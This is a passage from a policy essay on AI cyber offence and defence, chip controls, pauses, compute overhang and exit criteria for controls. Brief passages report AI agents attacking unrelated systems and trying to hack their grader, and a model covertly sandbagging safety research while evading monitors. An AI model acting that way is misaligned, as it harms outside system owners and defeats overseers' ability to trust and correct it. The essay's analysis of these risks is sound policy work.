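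A defender who puts in more effort than the attacker does better than this at every stage. The attacker's best result is N/4 flaws when both sides put in equal effort, and N/(4R) when the defender puts in R times as much. If N is 100, a tenfold advantage reduces the attacker's best result from 25 flaws to 2.5.

The model assumes that the attacker and defender search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if they use the same AI model. The best evidence available to Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that two human researchers seldom found the same flaw.

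The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, developers add them with new code, and a better AI model can find old flaws that its predecessor missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox. Each big improvement in AI therefore partly restarts the search, and the early stage of a search favours attackers.

### A race to find 100 flaws

A second model, with invented numbers, adds time. A program has 100 flaws, and the attacker would take 100 weeks on average to find any particular one. A defender with r times as much compute searches r times as fast. The chance that the defender finds a given flaw first is r/(r + 1), so the chance of finding all 100 first is

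(r / (r + 1))<sup>100</sup>

The defender's chance of finding every flaw first is less than 0.01% with 10 times the attacker's compute, 37% with 100 times and 90% with 1,000 times. The defender needs about 144 times as much compute for an even chance.

If users take L weeks to install each fix, the attacker has L more weeks to find the same flaw while it still works. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use at some point is then

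100 × [1 − r/(r + 1) × e<sup>−L/100</sup>]

The last column below also gives the defender the AI model 17 weeks before the attacker, or just under four months.

| Defender's compute (attacker = 1) | Fixes installed at once | After 1 week | After 12 weeks | After 12 weeks, with a 17-week head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 56 | 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 12 | Almost none |
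| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 | Almost none |

If fixes take 12 weeks to install, raising the defender's advantage from 100-fold to 1,000-fold saves only about one flaw, while cutting the wait to one week saves ten.

The head start barely helps a defender with no more compute than the attacker, because most of the flaws are still undiscovered when the attacker begins. A defender with 100 times as much compute finds nearly all of them in the first five weeks, and users then have 12 weeks to install the fixes. So a four-month delay could be very useful for a program that defenders search intensively.

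For industrial equipment that takes two years to update, the attacker can use 65 of the 100 flaws even if the defender has 100 times as much compute. The head start only reduces that to 59.

These numbers don't translate directly into successful attacks. One flaw can be enough to break into a simple program, but an attack on a modern browser usually has to combine several, so fixing any one of them can stop the attack.

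### When a fix gives away the flaw

The race understates the risk to slow installers because it assumes that the attacker has to search for each flaw. A published fix can give a flaw away, as in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test, in which GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files on the computer of anyone who loaded them, along with saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in.

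The model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Besides using published fixes, it had to find an unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, about 100 times the cost of each attack on Firefox, and failed. This suggests that good defences can make extra compute much less useful to attackers. But Mantell and Stewart caution that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed, and they expect more attacks of this kind on phones and routers as well as browsers.

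Defenders who use AI to fix flaws faster also give attackers more fixes to study. Epoch AI advises shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

Epoch AI's test and AISI's tests on simulated networks varied only the attacker's side. A direct test of the theory would give both sides the same model, vary their budgets separately, and count the flaws that attackers could still exploit after a realistic delay for installing fixes. Surveys about cyber incidents can also help. Epoch AI reports that its polls with Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The second poll was too early to reveal much about the attacks that Britain and Japan reported in the autumn.

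### Who has the compute, and how much goes to defence?

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at that time:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
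| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest for serving users.

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run is growing faster than the chips' rated speed suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the rise in computing power over the same period at 2.6-fold. Agents depend on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of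 October 2026, or billions using cheaper models, although delays in building data centres could hold up some of that compute.

These figures do not show how much compute goes to defence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the largest owners as using their chips mainly to rent to customers, run their own AI laboratories, and power products such as search and advertising. It cannot establish which use is largest. Security work could fall under any of them, and attackers can rent some of the same chips.

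Suppose defenders used 1% of the compute running at the end of 2025, or 160,000 H100-equivalents. A gang with 16 would have a ten-thousandth as much, but it could use all 16 on one program. If the defenders spread their compute evenly over 10,000 programs, they would also have 16 for each, and their advantage would disappear. If they concentrated on the 100 most important programs, they would have 1,600 for each, which is the 100-fold advantage in the race above. Defenders therefore need both enough chips and agreement on which programs matter most.

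A state is a more difficult opponent. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which counts the chips China makes itself. If both countries devoted the same share of their compute to finding software flaws, American defenders would have less than the tenfold advantage in the second row of the race. China could also concentrate on a few targets. Chip controls help to preserve the US lead in compute, so they may be useful for defence even after China has an equally good model.

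### Where more copies help less

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on saturation, meaning that a defender who spends enough can cover every weak point. A browser comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because its maker can search all the code, including new code before release, and fixes cost almost nothing to copy.

A company's own network is harder to saturate because its passwords, permissions and connections change every day. AI agents can check them repeatedly, but each company has to check its own. Someone also has to fix the problems found without stopping the business.

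Missile defence is Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a contest that defenders probably cannot saturate. Interceptors sometimes miss, and launching enormous numbers of them would make them get in each other's way. If A attacking missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target, and a missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

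Q × A × (1 − P)<sup>D/A</sup>

The same formula could roughly describe phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords, if an AI filter had to check every message. Suppose each check catches 90% of phishing messages and every missed message succeeds. With one check per message, 100 phishing messages produce 10 successes and 1,000 produce 100. To get back to 10 successes, the defender has to check each of the 1,000 messages twice, so ten times as many attacks require 20 times as much checking. This estimate is optimistic, because two copies of the same filter will often miss the same message.

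In biology, more compute mostly speeds up the parts of defence that happen on a computer. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Running a million copies of the model might produce more candidate vaccines, but would do much less to speed up the later stages of vaccine development. Screening DNA orders is an exception because it works more like software. AI can cheaply check more customers, and every supplier can install an improved screening program.

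| Defence | Can it cover every weak point? | What limits it? | Value of extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or cloud service | Nearly, for flaws that current models can find | Time to deliver fixes | High |
| Company network | Only with constant checking | Staff to make changes | Medium |
| Old industrial equipment | Rarely | Owners cannot install fixes | Low |
| Phishing filter | No | Each new message needs checking | Medium, but costs grow with attacks |
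| Screening of DNA orders | In principle | Suppliers that do not screen | Medium |
| Vaccines | No | Trials, factories and public acceptance | Low after the design stage |

The ratings in the last column are judgements, not measurements.

### Defenders who own no chips

Most hospitals, small firms and poor countries will never own much compute. They don't need it to protect widely used software, since a hospital in Kenya gets the same browser fix as a bank in New York. They still need someone to search for flaws in software that only they use, such as a small country's tax system, and to check how they have set up their own networks.

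The computing for those checks may be fairly cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest network was $168 a run. At that price, a country with 6,000 hospitals could pay for one run at each hospital every month for about $12 million a year. Real hospital networks could take longer to test, and the country would also have to pay people to supervise the tests, because a careless test could disrupt patient care. Fixing the problems found would cost more than the testing.

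For this reason, giving small organisations free computing time is probably less useful than giving them a finished service. Toner wants companies to use the newest models to build security software that can take advantage of each new model, and this would be one such service. A reader commenting on her essay pointed out that "automation isn't automatic", so using a frontier model against weaker ones still takes preparation.

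Early-access programmes such as Glasswing already give defenders some of the leading developers' advantage, but the developer decides who takes part. Ee and Kraprayoon's proposed government programme could reach organisations that matter to public safety but are not attractive customers. It would do the most good if it paid for staff and replacement equipment as well as models.

Open-weight models are another way to share defensive capability. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as criminals. A ministry left out of American developers' early-access programmes can run it on a rented server to look for flaws in its own systems. But criminals can start on the same day, so the ministry gets no head start, and it may have little more compute than they do. In the race described above, an attacker facing such a defender finds about half the flaws first, even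 if the defender installs every fix immediately.

American chip controls can make this worse for Brazil, Indonesia and the other countries named in the November 2026 rule, whose hospitals and utilities also need protection. Renting chips or buying a security service from abroad would avoid most of the problem if the supplier's government keeps access open during a crisis.

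## Would extra time make AI systems themselves safer?

Extra time could make AI systems safer, but only if the leading developers also slow down or use their lead to do safety research. Slowing their rivals isn't enough, because a model that escapes human control is dangerous as soon as its developer has it. Nobody knows how much safer an extra year would make AI systems, and informed estimates of the time needed range from a year or two to many years. A badly designed pause could also end in a burst of very fast progress.

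### When the leader's own model is the danger

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those systems, so keeping chips or models from criminals would not have prevented the attack. For the developer of such a model, there is no window between T-show and T-spread because they are the same date.

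Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument because people are used to adapting to the misuse of new tools but have no experience of machines smarter than themselves. She considers controls that target the frontier more realistic than controls on a fixed capability, and frontier controls are still relevant to loss of control because the most advanced models are the concern.

Chip controls can help by giving the leader more time to slow down without being overtaken. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around these estimates. In the model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted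 leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader, so the compute gap provides more than half of the available time. The numbers are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show why chip controls could matter for safety even though the controls don't make any model safer.

The leader would still have to use the extra time to make its AI systems safer. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring American companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving their models. Another of its options would bar companies from automating AI research with models less than nine months old.

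### Buterin's switch for the world's AI chips

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposed giving the world the means to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, which would slow everyone at once. He would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, and would add the means to cut compute only if liability seemed too weak.

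Each industrial AI chip would have a secure component that lets it run only if it receives three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers couldn't keep one company or army running while everyone else stopped. If any of the three bodies refused to sign, all the chips would stop. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

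Buterin argues that developers would lose little until someone used the kill switch. If a nearly superintelligent system began acting dangerously, using it would give people a year or two to prepare, and he thinks a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He expects compute to remain a good target for controls because AI's quality has depended on it through several generations of the technology. Exempting laptops avoids putting kill switches in people's homes, and the nuisance of a weekly connection would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. He also prefers equal limits on everyone to export controls, which assume that one side can be trusted.

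Old chips are a practical problem because the world already had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, and none of them needs these signatures. If they all stayed in use, a 90% cut would become possible only once the total had reached 200 million, and a 99% cut only at two billion. Retiring or modifying old chips would help. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a similar "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and concede that some of the hardware it needs is not ready to deploy.

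Better methods would also weaken the effect of the cut over time. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, developers with a tenth of their chips could do almost as much after two years as they could before the cut. With a hundredth of their chips, they could do about 9% as much. Progress on methods would probably be slower with so few chips, so the effect should last longer than in this calculation. Buterin calls the switch a stopgap because he expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

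A more serious objection is that the switch would deprive defenders of computing power. A browser company would lose the data centres it uses to find flaws, while a gang with gaming cards and a downloaded model would keep its computing power. Safety researchers would also lose most of their computing power. The signers could not exempt browser companies or safety researchers, because the design deliberately rules out exemptions.

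The scheme also needs nearly every chipmaking country to take part, including China. A government that controlled one of the three signing bodies could threaten to shut down AI services worldwide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Buterin's switch would also stop those states, but only if their chips obeyed it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists other ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development underground or becoming permanent.

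### What happens when a pause ends

Compute overhang is how much developers could quickly improve their systems if a restriction ended, especially by training with more compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute.

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years while the world's compute doubles every six months. When the ban ends, developers have 16 times as much compute as when it began. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research would go four times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses a steeper estimate, in which each tenfold increase in compute makes progress about five times as fast, so progress would be almost seven times as fast.

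Forethought criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI software progress from about 2030. Chip production would continue, increasing compute 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The estimate assumes that AI systems that improve their successors advance five times as fast for each tenfold increase in compute. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, they could advance 25 times as fast (5<sup>2</sup>), and a year of progress would take about two weeks. In 2040 the factor would be about 600 (5<sup>4</sup>), and a year of progress would take less than a day. Nobody has tested such a rule over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, and something else, such as slow experiments, could limit progress. New algorithms would also accumulate, since companies could publish them even though the agreement barred their use.

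Overhang can weaken an agreement before it ends. In Gan's scenario, a country that cheats at the start of a pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one that cheats after two years of chip growth needs only 5.7 months. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

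A large jump would happen only if factories kept making chips during the pause, someone paid for them, the restriction ended suddenly, and developers could quickly turn the extra compute into better models. Buterin's switch might cause less overhang than Plan A, because companies would have little reason to buy chips they couldn't run. A rule that still let them serve customers would keep demand for chips high. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no examples, which is mildly reassuring, but few technologies have depended on an input that grew as fast as compute.

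*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes between overhang making a pause harmful and overhang making it less useful. If progress only catches up with its old trend, people have still had extra time to prepare. In Gan's model, catching up quickly can even reduce risk, because developers spend less time with each dangerous AI system. A 12-month pause at the start of the model's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing, while a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it. However, the model assumes that each advance is equally dangerous however fast it comes, and people who worry about overhang dispute that assumption.

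Governments could avoid most of the hardware overhang by pausing chip production. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new compute and chip factories while software improves slowly. If the limit proved too strict, governments could allow more chips later, which would be easier than persuading owners to destroy existing data centres. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Developers short of compute might also turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

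Governments could instead return compute gradually. Going from 1% to 100% takes between six and seven doublings, so doubling compute every three months would spread the return over about 20 months. Buterin's signatures turn on every chip at once, so the scheme would need to change to allow this. For instance, the signers could begin with signatures that let chips run for only a few hours a week. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues for slowing progress rather than halting it, which would also avoid a sudden restart.

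| Way of slowing down | Do unused chips pile up? | Compute for safety research | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off industrial chips | Yes, if companies keep buying them | Very little | Nearly every country has to take part |
| Stop making chips | No | Limited to existing chips | Methods leak to secret projects |
| Limit the share used to improve models | No, but compute for a later jump grows | More than now | Auditors have to check how companies use chips |
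| Delay using new models for AI research | No, but compute for a later jump grows | About the same | Auditors have to recognise AI research |

### Does alignment research turn time into safety?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei thinks extra time for it would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults researchers want to understand, and he believes another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

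In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The measures that companies are discussing would gain far less time. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. The group's model suggests that postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

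Much of the disagreement is about how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk it removes. In his scenario, researchers have to cut the danger from the final model 57-fold. With all of a developer's compute, they can halve it every 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. If they were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, but the leader has to finish within 30 or be overtaken. If the research achieved nothing, slowing down could harm people by exposing them to dangerous models for longer. Setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

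The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Safeguards have improved, and GPT-6 Astra refuses far more disallowed hacking requests than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But OpenAI found in November that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors mostly missed this. Britain's AISI reported in December that models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

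These last two findings matter more for loss of control than better refusals do, because refusals stop people from misusing a model but don't show overseers what it is doing when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI's finding also weakens the case for having AI do most of the alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that AIs doing this research would need time too, and they would need more if they covertly did poor work. Still, people discovered these faults by studying strong models, which supports Amodei's view that there is now something useful to do with extra time.

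Alignment research also needs compute, and according to the AI Futures Project, some of it needs a lot, either for experiments or for monitoring models in use. A pause that moved compute from improving models to studying them would therefore do more for safety than one that switched off the chips. Companies could cheat by labelling ordinary development as safety research, and auditors would struggle to tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that cheated would help its competitors.

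A month of delay is probably worth more when models are very capable, because they are more dangerous then and can help more with safety research. But a fixed limit on the share of compute used to improve models gains most of its time before models reach that point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In his model, the longest delays make sense when safety progress is fairly slow but steady, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and usually pointless if it is very slow.

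Bostrom also considers the harm of waiting, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the risk x of it killing everyone was below about 97%, from (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. This calculation compares an immediate launch with never launching, and it includes only people alive today. Giving weight to future generations could justify a much longer delay.

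A government that wants to slow AI development at a late stage has to keep its lead until then. Chip controls can help it do so, but the AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign intelligence services. If China could steal each new model soon after an American company trained it, the United States would have little lead to use for safety work, however few chips China had.

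## How would anyone know when to relax the controls?

A government could tell when to relax its controls only if it had said in advance which defences it was waiting for and someone independent tested them. No well-known control on compute works this way. The United States relaxed its limits on exports of fast computers and encryption around 2000 mainly because the limits were hard to enforce and American companies feared losing sales, and defences played almost no part in the decision.

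### What current rules provide for

An exit criterion is a condition, set by a government in advance, for relaxing a control. The European Union has a procedure for changing its compute threshold but no such condition. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the European Commission must amend the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. The article does not mention defences, and the threshold does not limit anyone's access to chips.

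Updating the threshold to follow the state of the art could mean raising or lowering it. If a capability needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 and the requirement falls threefold each year, a developer could reach it with about 4×10<sup>23</sup> in 2026. A regulator worried about that capability should lower the threshold, while one interested only in the most capable models should raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission made a review a priority for 2026 but had not committed to a change by April, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

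American administrations have tightened and loosened the chip rules at their own discretion, but some bills in Congress would set a minimum period for controls. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), as introduced, would require officials to refuse every licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to China and other adversaries. After 30 months, the Commerce Secretary could change the technical limits with the approval of an official review committee and after briefing Congress. The briefing would have to cover China's AI companies, its military and cyber capabilities, and the American lead in computing, but not whether American hospitals had become harder to attack.

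### Open-ended controls and fixed dates

Without a criterion for lifting it, a temporary control can easily outlast its purpose. Officials have a reason to keep it in place, because they will be blamed if they lift it shortly before an attack, while the losses from keeping it a year too long are hard to trace. Each new model also brings new dangers, so there is always a reason to wait for one more defence.

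The purpose of the controls can also change. A government may restrict chips to slow the spread of hacking tools, then keep the restriction to stay ahead of China, which patching software won't achieve. Harithas warns in his CSIS study that a policy without clear measures of success can drift, with analysts measuring whatever is easiest to count.

A single end date, set years ahead, prevents this but ends the controls regardless of progress on defences. The EU had a similar problem with a start date when its rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026 but the technical standards companies needed were late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start to the availability of standards or other support. The final law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), instead moved the start to fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028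 and required the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily than around a readiness test, but the standards could be late again.

### Three ways to end a control

A legislature can make a control expire unless it votes to renew it. The control's supporters then have to make the case for keeping it, but renewal can become routine, or a government can get round the expiry. The Export Administration Act, the main American law on exports of civilian goods with military uses, lapsed in 1994. Presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls going for most of the next 24 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* listed letting them continue to do so as one of Congress's options.

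Another design raises the limit as technology improves. It is easy to run, because officials can look up a chip's speed, and it keeps ordinary products out of the licensing system. But it loosens the controls as fast chips become common, whether or not anyone can defend against what people will do with them.

A government could also relax a control when defences pass stated tests. Of these designs, only this one measures readiness, but it could keep a control in place forever if the tests are too strict or nobody has a reason to finish the defences. Defenders may also focus on passing the tests instead of stopping attackers.

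Combining an expiry date with published test results would probably work best. The control would expire on a set date unless lawmakers renewed it after seeing the results. Failed tests would not extend it automatically, and lawmakers could base their vote on better evidence than forecasts.

### Fast computers, 1993 to 2002

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell a sufficiently fast computer to countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Presidents changed the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO).

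Most of the increase came at the end. In 1996, the limit for these countries was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. A single limit of 28,000 replaced both in August 2000. It rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributed the rise to 85,000 to rapid technological advances. But the limit rose almost sevenfold in those 17 months, much faster than computers were improving.

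The limit rose partly to catch up with what people could already build. By February 2000, people had linked ordinary machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit set that August. A research centre in India had also built a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because they couldn't stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. The Defense Department was less sure, and an October 2001 analysis found that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer. Clusters were also hard to operate because owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would normally do.

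The case for the final increase was much weaker. It began with a letter from an industry group, whose members told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the government had listed as makers of these servers and found that only one was producing them. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and senior officials said it lacked the resources to do so. The old limit also blocked little trade. In 2001, Commerce received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China.

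Defence officials told GAO that they based the new level on the market and on what they thought they could still control, not on military uses, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), when the government relaxed the controls earlier, in 1996, it had also not yet worked out how countries such as India and Pakistan might use the machines for military purposes.

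A US law for fiscal year 2000 required an annual assessment of the combined effect of sensitive exports and of the countermeasures the country might need. In December 2000, GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out countermeasures to foreign military uses of fast computers, whether or not their export had needed a licence. By the summer of 2002, the department had not completed the required studies, and the limit had gone up twice in the meantime. A legal duty to study defences is therefore not enough if a government can relax the control without doing the study.

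It is hard to tell whether the relaxation did any harm, because more than 700 checks on how Chinese buyers were using American computers were still outstanding in January 2002, and China decided when inspectors could visit. A government that wants to learn from relaxing a control needs a way to monitor the effects.

### Encryption, 1998 to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so a long key can make guessing hopeless. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption because its police and intelligence services wanted to be able to read messages.

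The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in two large steps. In September 1998 it allowed exports of strong encryption to protect financial, health and business data, as Route Fifty's *White House OKs export of some strong encryption* (1998) reported. A year later, the White House announced a much broader change in *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999). After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length, without a licence, to non-government buyers everywhere except seven countries that Washington considered sponsors of terrorism. New regulations followed in January 2000.

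Political and commercial pressure seems to have been the main trigger for loosening the rules on encryption exports. Industry and privacy groups had lobbied Congress, where five committees had worked on a bill to loosen them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Foreign companies were also selling encryption, and the Cato Institute asked how anyone could stop software from spreading over the internet. Computers had also become able to break the weaker encryption that companies could export freely. In July 1998, privacy campaigners used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

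Defences played a small part in the decision. On the day of the 1999 announcement, President Clinton sent Congress a bill that would have authorised $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre, according to a White House text reproduced by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999). The centre was meant to help police deal with encrypted evidence. But the new export policy did not depend on the bill, which Congress never passed. The administration relaxed the rules before it had the money to limit the harm it expected. Widescreen Review quotes Attorney General Janet Reno as saying that the policy "will mean that more terrorists and criminals will use encryption".

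There was a good argument for relaxing the controls on encryption, because encryption is itself a defence. Relaxing them let foreign banks and hospitals buy better protection for their data, and waiting would have left them exposed. The same argument applies to AI models that find software flaws, and somewhat less directly to the chips that run them. It applies less well to the fast computers of the 1990s, which mattered for security mainly in weapons design and other military work.

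Both precedents suggest that temporary controls on AI chips could end too early as easily as too late. Without an exit criterion, the controls may last as long as their supporters are stronger than their opponents, then end because chips have become common or the industry has lobbied successfully, even if a waterworks still couldn't survive an attack.

### Tests an outside body could run

The criteria below are illustrative, and their pass marks are invented. They apply to one stated level of hacking or biological capability, so a more capable model next year would require additional tests without changing these.

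| Area | Illustrative criterion | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 90% of hospitals and utilities install an urgent fix within 14 days | Check a random sample after each of five urgent fixes |
| Software | Maintainers fix 95% of confirmed serious flaws within 90 days | Follow random reports to the 500 most widely used open-source projects |
| Software | A model with the stated capability and $10,000 of compute could take over fewer than 1% of hospital networks | Run supervised attacks on randomly chosen hospitals |
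| Biology | Suppliers stop 95% of disguised orders for DNA that they should refuse | Order harmless test sequences without warning |
| Biology | Laboratories report an unfamiliar virus within seven days of sampling | Secretly add harmless marker DNA to samples |
| Biology | 90% of essential workers have a fitted respirator within 48 hours of an alert | Hold unannounced drills in random towns |

Software would probably fail these tests today, since organisations take months to install fixes and Anthropic's public ledger records few repairs. The biological criteria would apply in addition to longer-term goals such as cleaner indoor air.

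A simple calculation shows how many hospitals the attack test would need. If a fraction f of all hospitals are vulnerable, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all survive is

(1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of hospitals were vulnerable, 299 tested hospitals would all withstand the attacks only about 5% of the time. So if none of the 299 was breached, officials could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of hospitals were vulnerable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 a run, ten attempts on each hospital would cost about $500,000 for computing, plus supervision.

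But a good defence would often fail a test that strict. If only 0.3% of hospitals were vulnerable, at least one of the 299 tested would fail about 59% of the time, and the control would stay in place. Testing more hospitals and allowing a few failures would make this less likely.

Average results can also mislead, because an attacker who wants DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Testers should therefore look for the worst suppliers as well as measure the average. They should also change their test orders often, or suppliers may learn to recognise them.

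Passing the software tests would remove only one reason for controlling chips. A government that also uses the controls to limit China's military computing, or to give its own developers time for safety research, would need a separate criterion for each aim.

### The cost of releasing too early or too late

Suppose officials have to choose between relaxing a control now and waiting a year. Waiting costs C in lost sales and other harm, and gives defenders enough time to finish. The chance that defences are not ready today is p. If they are not, relaxing the control now adds q to the chance of a catastrophe that would cause damage D. Waiting is cheaper on average if

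p × q × D > C

If C is $20 billion, p is 20% and q is 1% (all invented figures), the expected damage from relaxing now is 0.2 × 0.01 × D, or 0.2% of D.

| Assumed size of the catastrophe | Expected damage from relaxing now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.2 billion | $20 billion | Relax |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $20 billion | Relax |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion | Equal |
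| $100 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion | Wait |

People who agree about how ready the defences are can still disagree about whether to relax the controls, because they have different catastrophes in mind. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, relaxing the controls would be cheaper than keeping them even if the defences were certainly not ready. If it would cost $100 trillion, nearly a year's output of the world economy, officials should wait until there is less than a 2% chance that the defences are unready. This is a reason to set a stricter standard for engineered pandemics than for most cyberattacks.

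A very large D might seem to justify keeping the controls forever, but it doesn't if the controls also make a catastrophe more likely. They could do that by depriving defenders of computing power or by worsening relations between nuclear powers. If a year of controls adds r to the chance of a catastrophe of the same size, waiting is cheaper only if

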